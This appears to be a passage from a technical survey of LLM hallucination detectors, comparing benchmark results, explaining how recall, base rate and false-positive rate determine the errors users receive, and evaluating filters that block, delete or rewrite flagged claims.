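FaithBench contains summaries that are hard for detectors by design. Bao and colleagues ran five detectors on summaries from Vectara's leaderboard: two Google models, HHEM-2.1-Open, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 as judges. They kept passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries, reasoning that annotators' time was better spent on these than on obvious hallucinations.

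Guessing on the resulting test gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. GPT-4-Turbo scored 57.7%, GPT-4o 56.3%, HHEM-2.1-Open 51.4% and GPT-3.5 44.9%. All four models are now old.

These scores understate the detectors' average accuracy because of how the summaries were selected. If five detectors split three to two on a summary, at most three of them can be right, so their average accuracy on such summaries can't exceed 60%. If one summary in ten is contested, a detector that is right on 95% of ordinary summaries and 55% of contested ones would be right on 91% overall. In a later comparison by Tamber and colleagues, HHEM-2.1-Open's balanced accuracy was 52.6% on FaithBench and between 64.4% and 76.6% on three other datasets.

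FaithBench chose its summaries by disagreement among five detectors, which makes them harder to judge than summaries in ordinary use but leaves out most errors that all five missed.

Newer judges did better on FaithBench, partly because Tamber and colleagues changed the scoring by leaving out the benign and questionable summaries. With Bao and colleagues' prompt template, GPT-4o scored 62.5% and OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a reasoning model from 2025, scored 63.3%. With a better prompt, GPT-4o scored 65.9% and o3-mini-high 68.8%, so the newer model scored only about one to three points higher.

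Ding and colleagues found a larger difference between models. They took source documents from FaithBench, added summaries by GPT-5 and two other models, and had two annotators label all 2,044 sentences. The scores below leave out sentences that are ambiguous or depend on outside knowledge:

| Detector | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.7% | 68.1% |
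| Qwen3 235B | 39.0% | 80.1% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 25.7% | 55.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.3% | 90.1% |

DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, caught three times as many unfaithful sentences as DeepSeek-V3, which does not. GPT-5 led but still missed 29% of the unfaithful sentences. Its lead may be slightly inflated, because it was one of five models whose disagreements with the annotators prompted a review of the labels.

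Under a strict definition of hallucination, the judges also missed most of the sentences left out of those scores. For example, one article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus wore a green jacket, and its summary says that he won the Masters Tournament. This follows only if the reader knows that the winner receives a green jacket. About 9% of the sentences depended on this kind of outside knowledge, and the judges mostly labelled them faithful. Giving GPT-5 the web pages that the annotators had consulted made it more precise when it labelled sentences as dependent on outside knowledge, but it did not find more of them.

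### Overstatement, lost attribution and omission

Small changes of meaning are common enough to matter. In *MEMERAG*, Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues (2025) had native speakers label RAG answers that older models, such as Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, had written in five languages. In English, 6.8% of sentences shifted the nuance of the source, while 4.5% contradicted it.

LLM judges can find some errors of this kind that people overlook. *Averaging Bias* (2026) examines summaries that human annotators had labelled faithful but in which all five LLM judges flagged at least one sentence. An annotator reviewed 78 of the flagged sentences and confirmed that 61 (78%) were unfaithful. These included overstatements and claims attributed to the wrong source. The review covered only summaries that every judge had flagged, so it does not measure how many such errors the judges missed.

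A detector that looks for lost attribution can raise many false alarms. *FACTWASH* (2026) presents a check for rewrites that turn hearsay into fact. On a set of older news summaries, it blocked 37.5% of the sentences that all three annotators had called clean, down from 65% before its developers fixed two defects. One reason is that a news summary can often drop "according to the AP" without misleading anyone. The check was built for an AI system's stored memory, where a rumour that loses its attribution could later look like established fact.

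*Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (2026) reports that omissions are harder to detect than additions. It tested Ministral-3B, a small model trained to classify errors in summaries of software faults. The most common explanation, for 73 of the 163 errors analysed, was that missing or implicit information is hard to notice.

### Repeated errors and similar numbers

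Like SelfCheckGPT, a method called semantic entropy compares several answers to the same prompt, so it misses errors the generator makes every time. It groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. If all the answers fall into one group, the entropy is zero, even if they are wrong.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested four models, including GPT-5.4. Among prompts that led to a hallucination, all the sampled answers fell into one group 39% of the time for a set of ambiguous questions and 99% of the time for summaries of financial texts.

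The 99% doesn't necessarily mean that the model repeated exactly the same error. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers whose embeddings were similar enough, and two summaries that differ only in one figure can have nearly identical embeddings. For GPT-5.4's financial summaries, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.492, no better than guessing, while a version that uses the degree of similarity instead of fixed groups reached 0.750. When GPT-5.4 read amounts from handwritten cheques, the AUROCs were 0.500 and 0.774. Some of the answers therefore differed even though the standard method grouped them together.

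When the generator's answers agree, its confidence in its words can help detect hallucinations, but not reliably. Depending on the dataset, the generator was more confident in 21% to 56% of the hallucinated cases where the answers agreed than in the typical sound answer. A newer generator does not remove this weakness, because neither agreement nor confidence involves checking the answer against the source.

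### Questions, summaries and structured data

Parchiev and colleagues compared detectors on RAGTruth's three tasks in August 2026. These are the AUROC scores for whole responses:

| Detector | Question answering | Summarisation | Data-to-text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B judge, trained | 0.935 | 0.918 | 0.934 |
| GPT-5.4-mini judge, untrained | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.868 |
| Probe on Qwen3-4B | 0.869 | 0.828 | 0.853 |
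| Qwen3-4B judge, untrained | 0.761 | 0.642 | 0.790 |
| ModernBERT classifier, trained | 0.802 | 0.622 | 0.796 |
| DeBERTa classifier, trained | 0.816 | 0.630 | 0.490 |

Summarisation was the hardest task for every detector except DeBERTa. RT4CHART also had its lowest recall on summaries in RAGTruth-Enhance, at 83%, compared with 89% for question answering and 98% for data-to-text. Summaries are probably harder because the correct sentences mask the wrong one, which is the reason Zhang and colleagues gave for HHEM's low recall on them.

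Newer and better-trained judges narrow this gap considerably. The two classifiers, both older kinds of model, were only modestly better than guessing on summaries, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.820 without training and the trained Qwen judge scored 0.918. But part of the Qwen judge's lead probably comes from learning patterns in RAGTruth's labels.

F1 is misleading on the data-to-text task because most responses there are hallucinated. DeBERTa does no better than guessing by AUROC, but its F1 is 0.783, close to what a filter would get by flagging every response.

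### Code and tool output

Coding assistants answer from program files, test results and the output of other software, which most detectors never saw in training. Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, built a test from real software fixes. They had a model insert small errors into correct answers, such as a wrong value or a call to a function that doesn't exist, and recorded exactly which characters had changed. These are the scores by span on code:

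| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LettuceDetect-large, 2025 | 0.112 | 0.373 | 0.17 |
| gpt-oss-120b judge | 0.135 | 0.501 | 0.21 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra judge | 0.132 | 0.589 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, retrained on code | 0.596 | 0.609 | 0.60 |

The judges' main problem was false alarms. They found more than half of the erroneous text but also marked a lot of correct code, often because it was new and so did not appear in the source files. Whether a new line of code is justified depends on the developer's request, and sometimes on a definition in another file. MiniCheck 7B flagged practically every answer, so it had 100% recall but 50% precision on a test where half the answers contained an error.

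On tool output, the retrained detector reached a span F1 of 0.72, compared with 0.33 for gpt-oss-120b used as a judge. The judge did much better on ordinary prose, scoring between 0.60 and 0.67 on research papers, software documentation and Wikipedia pages. The errors the retrained detector still missed in tool output were often a single version number, count or file name copied wrongly into an otherwise correct answer.

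Retraining a much smaller model narrowed the gap on code, whereas using newer general-purpose judges hardly did. But the retrained detector was trained on errors produced in the same way as those in the test, an advantage that also made HaluEval look easy. On RAGTruth's natural errors, its span F1 was 0.57. It would probably score below 0.60 on mistakes that coding assistants make without being told to.

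### Languages other than English

Detectors that use a model's internal activity tend to do worse in languages the model handles less well. The detector in *MultiHaluDet* (2026), which uses the hidden states of the older Mistral-7B, scored 98.4% on HaluEval in English, 96.2% in French and 78.5% in Amharic. HaluEval's errors are synthetic, so the detector would probably score lower on natural errors in all three languages.

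*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* compares hallucination detection in English with detection in German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, using questions that models answered from memory. The models gave far fewer correct answers in the languages with less training data, but the drop in the detectors' accuracy was often several times smaller. Detectors trained only on English transferred poorly to other languages, though adding training examples in the target language reduced the loss. The retrained detector from Kovács and colleagues fits this pattern. It was trained on 14 languages, and the average overlap between the text it marked and the text annotators marked was 0.689 across all of them, compared with 0.724 in English.

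Hallucinations may also be more frequent in smaller languages. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, trained detectors for 30 European languages on synthetic errors and used them to measure hallucination rates for five models in four languages. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, had the highest rate, and the detectors flagged errors in up to 60% of its Icelandic answers. But the detectors may raise more false alarms in Icelandic, and ruling this out would require human labels in that language.

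Human labels may not be comparable across languages. Cruz Blandón and colleagues' annotators labelled 10.0% of English sentences as wrong reasoning, but at most 1.9% in German, Spanish, French and Hindi. They labelled only 8.5% of English sentences as direct paraphrases, compared with 41.7% of German ones. The questions differed between languages, which may explain part of the gap, but the annotators probably also applied the categories differently. A detector's recall for one type of error in English is therefore a poor guide to its recall for the same type in another language.

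## From a detection score to the share of hallucinations removed

A company can't work out how often its users will see a hallucination from its detector's recall alone, even if it knows the recall for the right language, task and kind of error. Users receive only the responses that pass the filter. The share of those responses that are still hallucinated, the delivered rate, depends on the base rate, the detector's recall and its false-positive rate.

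### The delivered rate

Let p be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, and assume that the filter blocks every response it flags. A share p of all responses are hallucinated and the filter misses 1 − r of them, so hallucinated responses that pass make up p(1 − r) of the total. A share 1 − p are sound and the filter passes 1 − f of them, so sound responses that pass make up (1 − p)(1 − f). Users receive both groups, which gives:

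delivered rate = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Ding and colleagues measure the same quantity under the name "selective risk".

A filter can reduce the hallucinated share of responses by less than its detector's recall. On RAGTruth, the detector that Mulakkayala and colleagues trained at Leiden University caught 740 of 943 hallucinated responses, a recall of 78.5%, and wrongly flagged 176 of 1,757 sound ones. If a filter blocked every flagged response, users would receive 203 hallucinated responses and 1,581 sound ones. The hallucinated share would fall from 34.9% to 11.4%, a reduction of 67%. Users would also lose 10% of the sound responses.

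Both percentages are correct. The number of hallucinated responses that reach users falls by 78.5%, from 943 to 203. Their share falls by less because blocking also shrinks the total. If b is the share of all responses that the filter blocks, then:

reduction in the hallucinated share = (r − b) / (1 − b)

Here b is 33.9%, which gives the 67%. The formula also shows why recall alone is a poor measure of a filter. A filter that blocked three quarters of all responses at random would have a recall of 75%, but r and b would be equal, so the hallucinated share wouldn't change.

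The 11.4% figure is probably too low. RAGTruth's original labels are incomplete, and any unlabelled hallucination among the 1,784 passed responses would raise it. The figure also comes from the best of the detector's five training runs, though three others scored similarly, with F1 between 0.775 and 0.793.

### The same recall at a lower base rate

Many companies will have a much lower base rate than RAGTruth's. The table shows the results for a hypothetical filter, with 75% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, on 10,000 responses at two base rates.

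| | Base rate 35% | Base rate 2% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucinated responses | 3,500 | 200 |
| Caught | 2,625 | 150 |
| Missed | 875 | 50 |
| Sound responses blocked | 650 | 980 |
| Precision | 80% | 13% |
| Delivered rate | 13.0% | 0.56% |
| Reduction in hallucinated share | 63% | 72% |

At the higher base rate, most of the blocked responses are hallucinated, but so are about one in eight of the responses that users receive. At the lower base rate, about one in 177 responses that users receive is hallucinated, and the filter blocks 980 sound responses along with 150 hallucinated ones. A team that reviewed the flags by hand would read seven or eight responses for each real hallucination it found. Whether that review is worth doing depends on how much harm the 150 errors would have done, and for a shop's help page it probably isn't.

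Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, found the same sharp drop in precision among tools that look for invented citations in scientific papers. These tools don't check text against a source, but the arithmetic is the same. At a base rate of 2%, which they consider realistic for a conference, about 16% of the flags from the most precise independent tool would be right, compared with fewer than one in 35 from the tools that flagged most freely.

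Companies rarely know their base rate exactly. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against impersonation, recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates. It also suggests checking only high-value decisions, where the base rate may be higher. A RAG developer could similarly filter only responses that contain amounts or dates, if errors are concentrated there.

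The table's assumption that recall stays at 75% when the base rate drops is doubtful. A low base rate usually means a better generator, whose remaining errors are probably harder to detect. Recall measured on the mistakes of 2023 models could therefore be higher than the recall a filter would achieve on a system that errs in 2% of its responses.

### Moving the threshold

The Leiden detector returns only yes or no, so the only adjustable threshold is in the second model, which checks the flagged responses claim by claim. The table shows what that model lets through at different thresholds when 17.4% of the claims are unsupported.

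| Threshold | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims flagged | Unsupported share of the claims that pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 952 (79%) | 1,098 (19%) | 5.2% |
| 0.50 | 1,035 (86%) | 1,549 (27%) | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 1,098 (91%) | 2,217 (39%) | 3.0% |
| Flag everything | 1,206 (100%) | 5,715 (100%) | nothing passes |

As the threshold rises, the filter flags more supported claims for each additional unsupported claim it catches. Raising it from 0.10 to 0.50 flags 5.4 more supported claims for each additional unsupported one, and raising it from 0.50 to 0.90 flags 10.6. A company that considers delivering one error as bad as losing ten supported claims would therefore stop at 0.50. The ratio is also higher when unsupported claims are rarer. If only 2% of the claims were unsupported and the model's error rates stayed the same, the step from 0.50 to 0.90 would flag about 110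 supported claims for each additional unsupported one.

The last row of the table shows the extreme case, a filter that blocks every response. It removes 100% of hallucinations but also every sound response. Any claim about the share of hallucinations removed is therefore incomplete without the share of sound responses lost.

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, provides an extreme example. The detector combined several measures of how similar a response is to its source. Sinha took roughly 600 hallucinated examples, or fewer for the smaller datasets, and set the threshold so that about 95% of hallucinations would be flagged. (Sinha calls this share "coverage", a word that Ding and colleagues use for the share of samples a detector accepts.) The method worked as intended, and recall was close to 95% on every dataset. The false-positive rate was another matter:

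| Dataset | Recall | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions, with answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| RAGTruth | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| HaluEval | 94.5% | 100% |

On HaluEval, the detector had a recall of 94.5% but also flagged every sound answer, so the few answers it let through were all hallucinations, a delivered rate of 100%. Someone who saw only the recall figures would think the detector worked equally well on all three datasets.

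Comparing detectors fairly requires fixing either their recall or their false-positive rate. Sinha also tried GPT-4o-mini as a judge on HaluEval, where it caught 67% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged 7% of the sound ones. At the same recall, Sinha estimates that the similarity detector would still flag about 78% of sound answers. In practice it is usually more useful to fix the false-positive rate, at say 1%, and compare recall, since a company knows roughly how many good responses it can accept losing. If a filter has 75% recall and 2% of responses are hallucinated, its false-positive rate must be no more than 1.5% for at least half of its flags to be right.

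*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows the same choice at a naturally occurring low base rate. It checked 1,161 authentic reviews of conference submissions against the papers under review. Experts had marked 20 of the reviews (1.7%) as hallucinated.

| Detector | Caught, of 20 | Sound reviews flagged, of 1,141 | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 | 376 (33.0%) | 5% |
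| Qwen3-32B | 19 | 337 (29.5%) | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 20 | 252 (22.1%) | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 3 (0.3%) | 85% |

GPT-OSS-120B has perfect recall, and Claude Opus 4.7 has the lowest. But an editor who used GPT-OSS-120B would lose or have to reread a third of the sound reviews to catch three more hallucinated ones than Claude does. If Claude did the filtering, 3 of the 1,141 reviews that passed (0.26%) would be hallucinated, which most editors would probably accept.

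A second detector can sometimes remove false alarms without losing much recall. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical RAG system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. The project evaluated the system's answers with a detector called Lynx, which caught almost all hallucinations but had a precision of only 0.36 to 0.57, partly because it also flagged refusals and incomplete answers. GPT-5 then reread every flagged answer and kept the flag only for contradictions and unsupported additions. This second step can lower recall but not raise it, because GPT-5 never rereads the answers that Lynx passed.

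### Why F1 and accuracy don't measure removal

Very different filters can have the same F1. Suppose two filters check the same 3,000 responses, of which 300 are hallucinated (the counts are invented):

| | Cautious filter | Lenient filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucinated responses caught | 270 | 180 |
| Hallucinated responses missed | 30 | 120 |
| Sound responses blocked | 180 | 20 |
| F1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
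| Accuracy | 93.0% | 95.3% |
| Delivered rate | 1.2% | 4.3% |

The lenient filter lets through four times as many hallucinations as the other, yet both have the same F1, and the lenient filter has higher accuracy because it makes fewer mistakes in total. An F1 of 0.72 doesn't mean that a filter removes 72% of hallucinations.

This happens with real detectors too. In Kim and colleagues' citation test, Mistral Large and DeepSeek-R1 both had an F1 of 0.74, but Mistral Large caught 72% of the false citations and wrongly flagged 25% of the valid ones, while DeepSeek-R1 caught 90% and wrongly flagged 62%. Kim and colleagues compare F1 only between tools tested on the same data and rely mainly on recall and the false-positive rate, which don't change just because hallucinations are more or less common.

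A filter that flags nothing also gets high accuracy when hallucinations are rare. In Lin and colleagues' test, it would score 98.3%, while GPT-OSS-120B, which caught every hallucination, scored 67.6%. When hallucinations are common, a detector can have high accuracy despite wrongly flagging much of the sound text. Sinha's similarity detector was 91.6% accurate on a set of GPT-3 biographies, 92% of which were hallucinated, but it wrongly flagged half of those without hallucinations.

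### Sampling error

The margin of error on a recall figure depends on how many hallucinated responses the test contained. If a detector catches 75 out of 100, the 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 66% to 82%. If it catches 750 out of 1,000, the interval runs from 72% to 78%. Adding responses without hallucinations doesn't narrow the interval, so at a base rate of 2%, a test needs about 5,000 labelled responses to include 100 hallucinated ones.

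The relative uncertainty is larger for the hallucinations that get through. A recall between 66% and 82% means the filter misses between 18% and 34% of hallucinations. If 2% of outputs contain hallucinations before filtering and the false-positive rate is 10%, the hallucination rate among delivered outputs could be between 0.40% and 0.77%.

For the Leiden detector, which caught 740 of 943, the interval is 76% to 81%. Lin and colleagues' test has only 20 hallucinated reviews, so the interval is 64% to 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 84% to 100% for GPT-OSS-120B. The test is too small to show which model has the higher recall, but the gap between 3 and 376 false alarms is far too large to be due to chance.

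When hallucinations are rare, an error in the estimated false-positive rate can matter more than an error in the estimated recall. Sinha estimates GPT-4o-mini's false-positive rate at 7%, with a 95% interval of 3.4% to 13.7%. With a recall of 67% and a base rate of 2%, the judge's precision would be 29% at the lower end of that interval and 9% at the upper end. This difference would affect how many reviewers a company needs to hire.

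These intervals are also too narrow, because they account only for chance in which responses were tested. RAGTruth has six responses to each source, and a detector that misreads a source may be wrong about several of them at once, so 943 hallucinated responses carry less information than 943 unrelated ones would. A detector's error rates can also change. When Kim and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 through the same service in May and again in September 2026, its false-positive rate on the same citations rose from 7.2% to 15.4%. In a smaller experiment, rewording the prompt changed false-positive rates by 10 to 37 percentage points, but the models' ranking stayed much the same.

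### Severity

In all of these figures, a wrong middle initial and a wrong drug dose each count as one hallucination. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors checked 12,999 sentences in clinical notes that a language model had written from consultation transcripts. They found hallucinations in 191 (1.47%). The paper classed 84 of these as major, meaning that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, and the other 107 as minor.

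Suppose a filter caught 143 of the 191 errors, a recall of 75%. It might have caught all 84 major errors and 59 minor ones, or all 107 minor errors and only 36 major ones, which would leave 48 major errors in the notes. A recall of 75% could therefore mean that the filter removed anywhere from 43% to 100% of the major errors, the ones that could hurt someone.

One remedy is to weight each error by its severity and divide the weight of the errors caught by the weight of all errors. If a major error counts ten times as much as a minor one, weighted recall is 95% for the filter that caught every major error and 49% for the one that caught every minor error. But the factor of ten is a judgement, and changing it changes the score. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), a test of models that read handwritten and printed prescriptions, avoids choosing weights by reporting counts in three tiers. The most serious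 tier is invented medications, followed by invented clinical values such as lab tests, and then invented administrative details, which are wrong but not dangerous. Counts also show whether a rate is based on a handful of errors or on hundreds.

It is less clear whether real detectors tend to miss the worst errors. Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, built a detector that predicts each word of a response from the source and flags words it can't predict with confidence. On RAGTruth's question-answering task, it found 82.7% of the hallucinated text but only 14% of the text that contradicted the source. The low rate for contradictions had little effect on the overall figure because they made up just 7.5% of the hallucinated text. A customer who reads the reverse of a company's policy is probably worse off than one who reads an unsupported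 aside, so for many uses this detector would leave the more harmful errors in place. This weakness comes partly from the detector's design, because a contradiction usually appears among words that closely match the source. Other detectors may do better.

Medical evidence is mixed. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested judges on errors deliberately inserted into records of clinical tasks. The judges did better on the most severe errors overall, mainly because many of those were wrong medication doses, which they were good at detecting. But most judges missed 18 of the more serious errors, all of them misreported clinical values. Some judges identified an error but still didn't flag the record.

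The most dangerous errors may also be too rare to affect recall much. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts confirmed 59 hallucinated items in answers about European heart-disease guidelines. Two thirds were near misses, such as a shifted numerical cut-off or a recommendation that sounded stronger than the original. Six items (10.2%) were invented attributions, described in the paper as the most dangerous kind. A filter could miss all six, catch the other 53, and still have a recall of about 90%.

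Severity differs between generators too. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) scored errors from 0 to 4 in answers that models gave from memory. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B were both wrong 58.6% of the time. But in the fitted curves for their more serious errors, errors became about 13 times rarer with each extra point of severity for Ministral, and only 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek. Two products with the same base rate and the same filter could therefore cause very different amounts of harm. However, the ranking of the models on this measure changed a great deal when Wang merged the nine severity levels into seven or five.

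Splitting recall by severity also reintroduces the sampling problem. If a test contains 100 hallucinations, ten of them severe, and the filter catches eight of those ten, the 95% interval for its recall on severe errors runs from 49% to 94%. A company that cares mainly about severe errors would have to collect many more of them, or write some itself and accept the drawbacks of synthetic tests.

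## What happens to flagged text: blocking, deleting and rewriting

The delivered rates in the previous section are for a filter that blocks every response it flags. Filters can also warn the reader, edit the response or prompt the model for a new one. The choice affects both how many errors users see and how much correct text they lose.

### Six ways to handle one claim

In the earlier example from Mulakkayala and colleagues' Leiden study, a claim combined an unsupported arrest date with a supported prison term. A filter that flags this claim has at least six options:

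| Action | What the reader gets | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Block the response | A fixed message | Loses every correct claim in the response |
| Warn the reader | The whole response and a warning | Leaves the error in place |
| Delete the claim | The response without this claim | Loses the prison term along with the date |
| Substitute source text | "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison." | May not fit the surrounding text |
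| Rewrite the claim | "She could face 15 years in prison." | May introduce a new error |
| Regenerate the response | A new response | Takes longer and may contain other errors |

AWS's reference page for its grounding check, *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter*, lists blocking but not deleting or rewriting. Blocking is wasteful when most of a response is sound. In the responses that the Leiden detector flagged, 17% of the claims were unsupported, so blocking those responses would discard nearly five supported claims for each unsupported one.

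The wording of the replacement message matters too. NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking*, part of the documentation for its NeMo Guardrails toolkit, suggests "I don't know the answer to that." A reader may conclude that the documents don't contain the answer, even when they do. The toolkit can instead show the response with a warning that it "is prone to hallucination and may not be accurate". This keeps the whole response, but the reader still has to find any error. With the hypothetical filter from the previous section and a base rate of 2%, about 87% of the warnings would be on sound responses, so users would probably learn to ignore them.

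Another toolkit, Guardrails AI, can delete sentences that a checker flags as hallucinated, or ask the model again with the failed check described in the new prompt, according to its documentation, *Error and Remediation*. Neither option works with streaming, so users have to wait for the whole response instead of seeing the words as the model writes them.

Regenerating also gives errors more chances to get through. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly every time, and the filter has a 75% chance of catching each wrong answer. With one attempt, a wrong answer reaches the user 25% of the time. With up to three attempts, this rises to 58% (1 − 0.75³) if the filter's misses are independent.

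### Correction features

Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, a service for checking model outputs, can rewrite unsupported text. katelynrothney (2024) explains in the company blog post *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* that customers wanted an alternative to blocking and that removing text can leave the rest incoherent. When the detector finds an unsupported sentence, it triggers a new request to a language model, which compares the sentence with the source. If the sentence has no content related to the source, the service may remove it. Otherwise, the model rewrites it to agree with the source before the user sees the response.

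In one example from Microsoft's documentation for the feature, *Groundedness detection*, a patient is called Kevin in the response but Jane in the source, and the service changes the name to Jane. In another, the source gives an interest rate of 4.5% "as of July 2024" and the response gives 5%. The corrected text, "The interest rate is 4.5%," matches the source's figure but omits the date, so someone reading it a year later could take an old rate for the current one.

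A corrector can also copy the source's mistakes. If the source is the tourist leaflet that misprints the Eiffel Tower's opening year as 1899, a corrector working as intended would change a correct 1889 to 1899.

Microsoft advertises on its product page that the service can "identify and correct" hallucinations. But the documentation still marks correction as a preview, lists English as the only language supported for detection, and gives no figure for how often the corrections are right.

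Vectara sells a similar tool. According to Vectara's *Hallucination correction*, it makes only the smallest changes needed to match the source and explains each one. Vectara's *HCMBench* describes a public toolkit for testing such correctors. The toolkit scores the edited text with hallucination detectors and uses ROUGE to check that the wording still resembles the original. Vectara's published result for its own corrector comes from a majority vote of three detectors, including its own HHEM. The ROUGE check would catch a corrector that deleted most of a response, but the ROUGE score of a long response would barely fall if the corrector deleted only the sentence that answers the question.

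### The Leiden repair experiment

Mulakkayala and colleagues compared deletion, substitution and rewriting on the same text, the 916 RAGTruth responses that their detector had flagged. A program split these responses into 7,926 claims, which their claim checker, the open model Qwen-2.5-32B, then scored for support. The 3,014 claims that scored below 0.50 went to repair under three strategies:

- Deletion removed every one of these claims.
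- Substitution replaced the claim with the source fragment that overlapped most with it, and deleted the claim if the fragment failed a safety check.
- Rewriting had a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, rewrite the claim. If the result failed the safety check, the system tried substitution and then deletion.

The safety check looked for numbers, dates and names that were missing from the source, and then ran the claim checker on the edited text.

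| | Deletion | Substitution | Rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claims rewritten | 0 | 0 | 913 |
| Claims replaced with source text | 0 | 766 | 459 |
| Claims deleted | 3,014 | 2,248 | 1,642 |
| Text kept | 64.3% | about 75% | 80.1% |

Even the rewriting strategy deleted more than half of the claims it received and rewrote only 30%. Its results therefore come from a cautious mix of all three actions. A system that accepted every rewrite would keep more text and probably more errors.

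Rewriting worked well on a set of computer instructions. One step in the response was to scroll to the "Default browser" section, which is named "Web browser" in the source. The rewriter corrected the name, whereas deletion removed the step and left the instructions incomplete.

Replacing rejected text with a sentence from the source failed in one restaurant description. The claim checker rejected the response's description of the ambiance as "classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements", and the system replaced it with a source sentence complaining that the menu was "too scattered and overwhelming". The new sentence is faithful to the source and counts as kept text, but it is an unrelated complaint, and the reader no longer gets a description of the ambiance.

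### How much each strategy removed

Three language models then judged all four versions of each response, including the original. A response counted as hallucinated if the judge marked at least one span in it.

| Judge | Original | Deletion | Substitution | Rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
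| Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

According to all three judges, every kind of repair reduced the number of hallucinated responses. Deletion reduced it the most, followed by substitution and then rewriting. This order also held within each of RAGTruth's three tasks, although Llama's small difference between substitution and rewriting could be due to chance.

This order is the most robust result of the experiment, but the design made it likely. All three strategies keep the claims that the checker accepted, but substitution and rewriting also add text, which gives a judge more places to find an error than deletion does.

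The size of the effect is much less certain. Deletion lowered the hallucinated share by 39.2 percentage points as measured by Qwen, but by 4.3 as measured by Gemma. Rewriting lowered it by 28.4 and 1.5 points, respectively.

The judges' verdicts before any repair help to explain this. Of the 176 flagged responses that RAGTruth's annotators had marked clean, Qwen labelled 74.4% as hallucinated, Llama 78.4% and Gemma 97.7%. Some of those verdicts are probably right, because RAGTruth's annotators missed many errors. But Gemma finds fault with nearly every response, so its verdicts can hardly show an improvement after repair.

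Qwen's estimate may be too high for a different reason. Qwen was also the claim checker, so the repair removed the claims it had flagged and kept the ones it had passed. With Llama, which did not check the claims, the measured fall for deletion was 26.1 points, two thirds of Qwen's figure.

A response still counts as hallucinated if repair removes four of its five errors, so the table could understate the improvement in long responses. The results also depend on the mix of tasks. By Qwen's count, deletion lowered the hallucinated share by about 48 percentage points in summaries and question answering but only 34 in data-to-text, which made up 63% of the responses. These percentages therefore can't safely be used to predict results for another company's system.

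### Damage to sound responses

The detector flagged 176 responses that annotators had marked clean, and repair edited 147 of them (83.5%). Deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each edited response. The 147 edited responses are about 8% of all the clean responses in the test set, because the detector correctly passed most of the others.

The claim checker caused most of this. At its threshold of 0.50, it flagged 85.8% of the unsupported claims, but only 40.1% of the claims it flagged were unsupported.

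The checker ranked claims fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.881, but its scores were not comparable across tasks. The median claim scored 0.971 in summaries and 0.562 in question answering. A threshold of 0.50 therefore sent 34% of summary claims and 50% of question-answering claims to repair. Separate thresholds might help, but Mulakkayala and colleagues did not test them. They also couldn't tell how many of the edits to responses labelled clean damaged correct text and how many removed errors the annotators had missed.

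The cardiology study described earlier, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, answers this question for a different system. GPT-5.4 answered questions from memory, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini checked each claim against the guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the claims that failed, up to three times. A manual audit then traced what happened to every claim that the checker had rejected at first:

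| Outcome | 59 real errors | 75 correct claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct in the final answer | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 |
| Made wrong, or wrong in a new way | 4 | 15 |
| Kept unchanged, still rejected or mixed | 9 | 25 |

Rewriting fully corrected 64% of the real errors, but it also introduced errors into 20% of the correct claims that the checker had wrongly rejected. The final answers contained 49 real errors that the checker still rejected, and rewriting had introduced 17 of them (35%).

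On balance, the system did much more good than harm. The audit had confirmed 284 instances of real errors before correction, and afterwards only 32 of 1,920 answers (1.7%) contained one of the 49. However, this count leaves out errors that the checker did not flag, including any that rewriting had made harder to detect. The loop stops when the checker flags nothing more, even if the answer is still wrong.

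A better checker would probably prevent some of the harm. GPT-5.4 reviewed 44 cases in which correction had done harm, and in 45.5% of them it would not have rejected the original claim.

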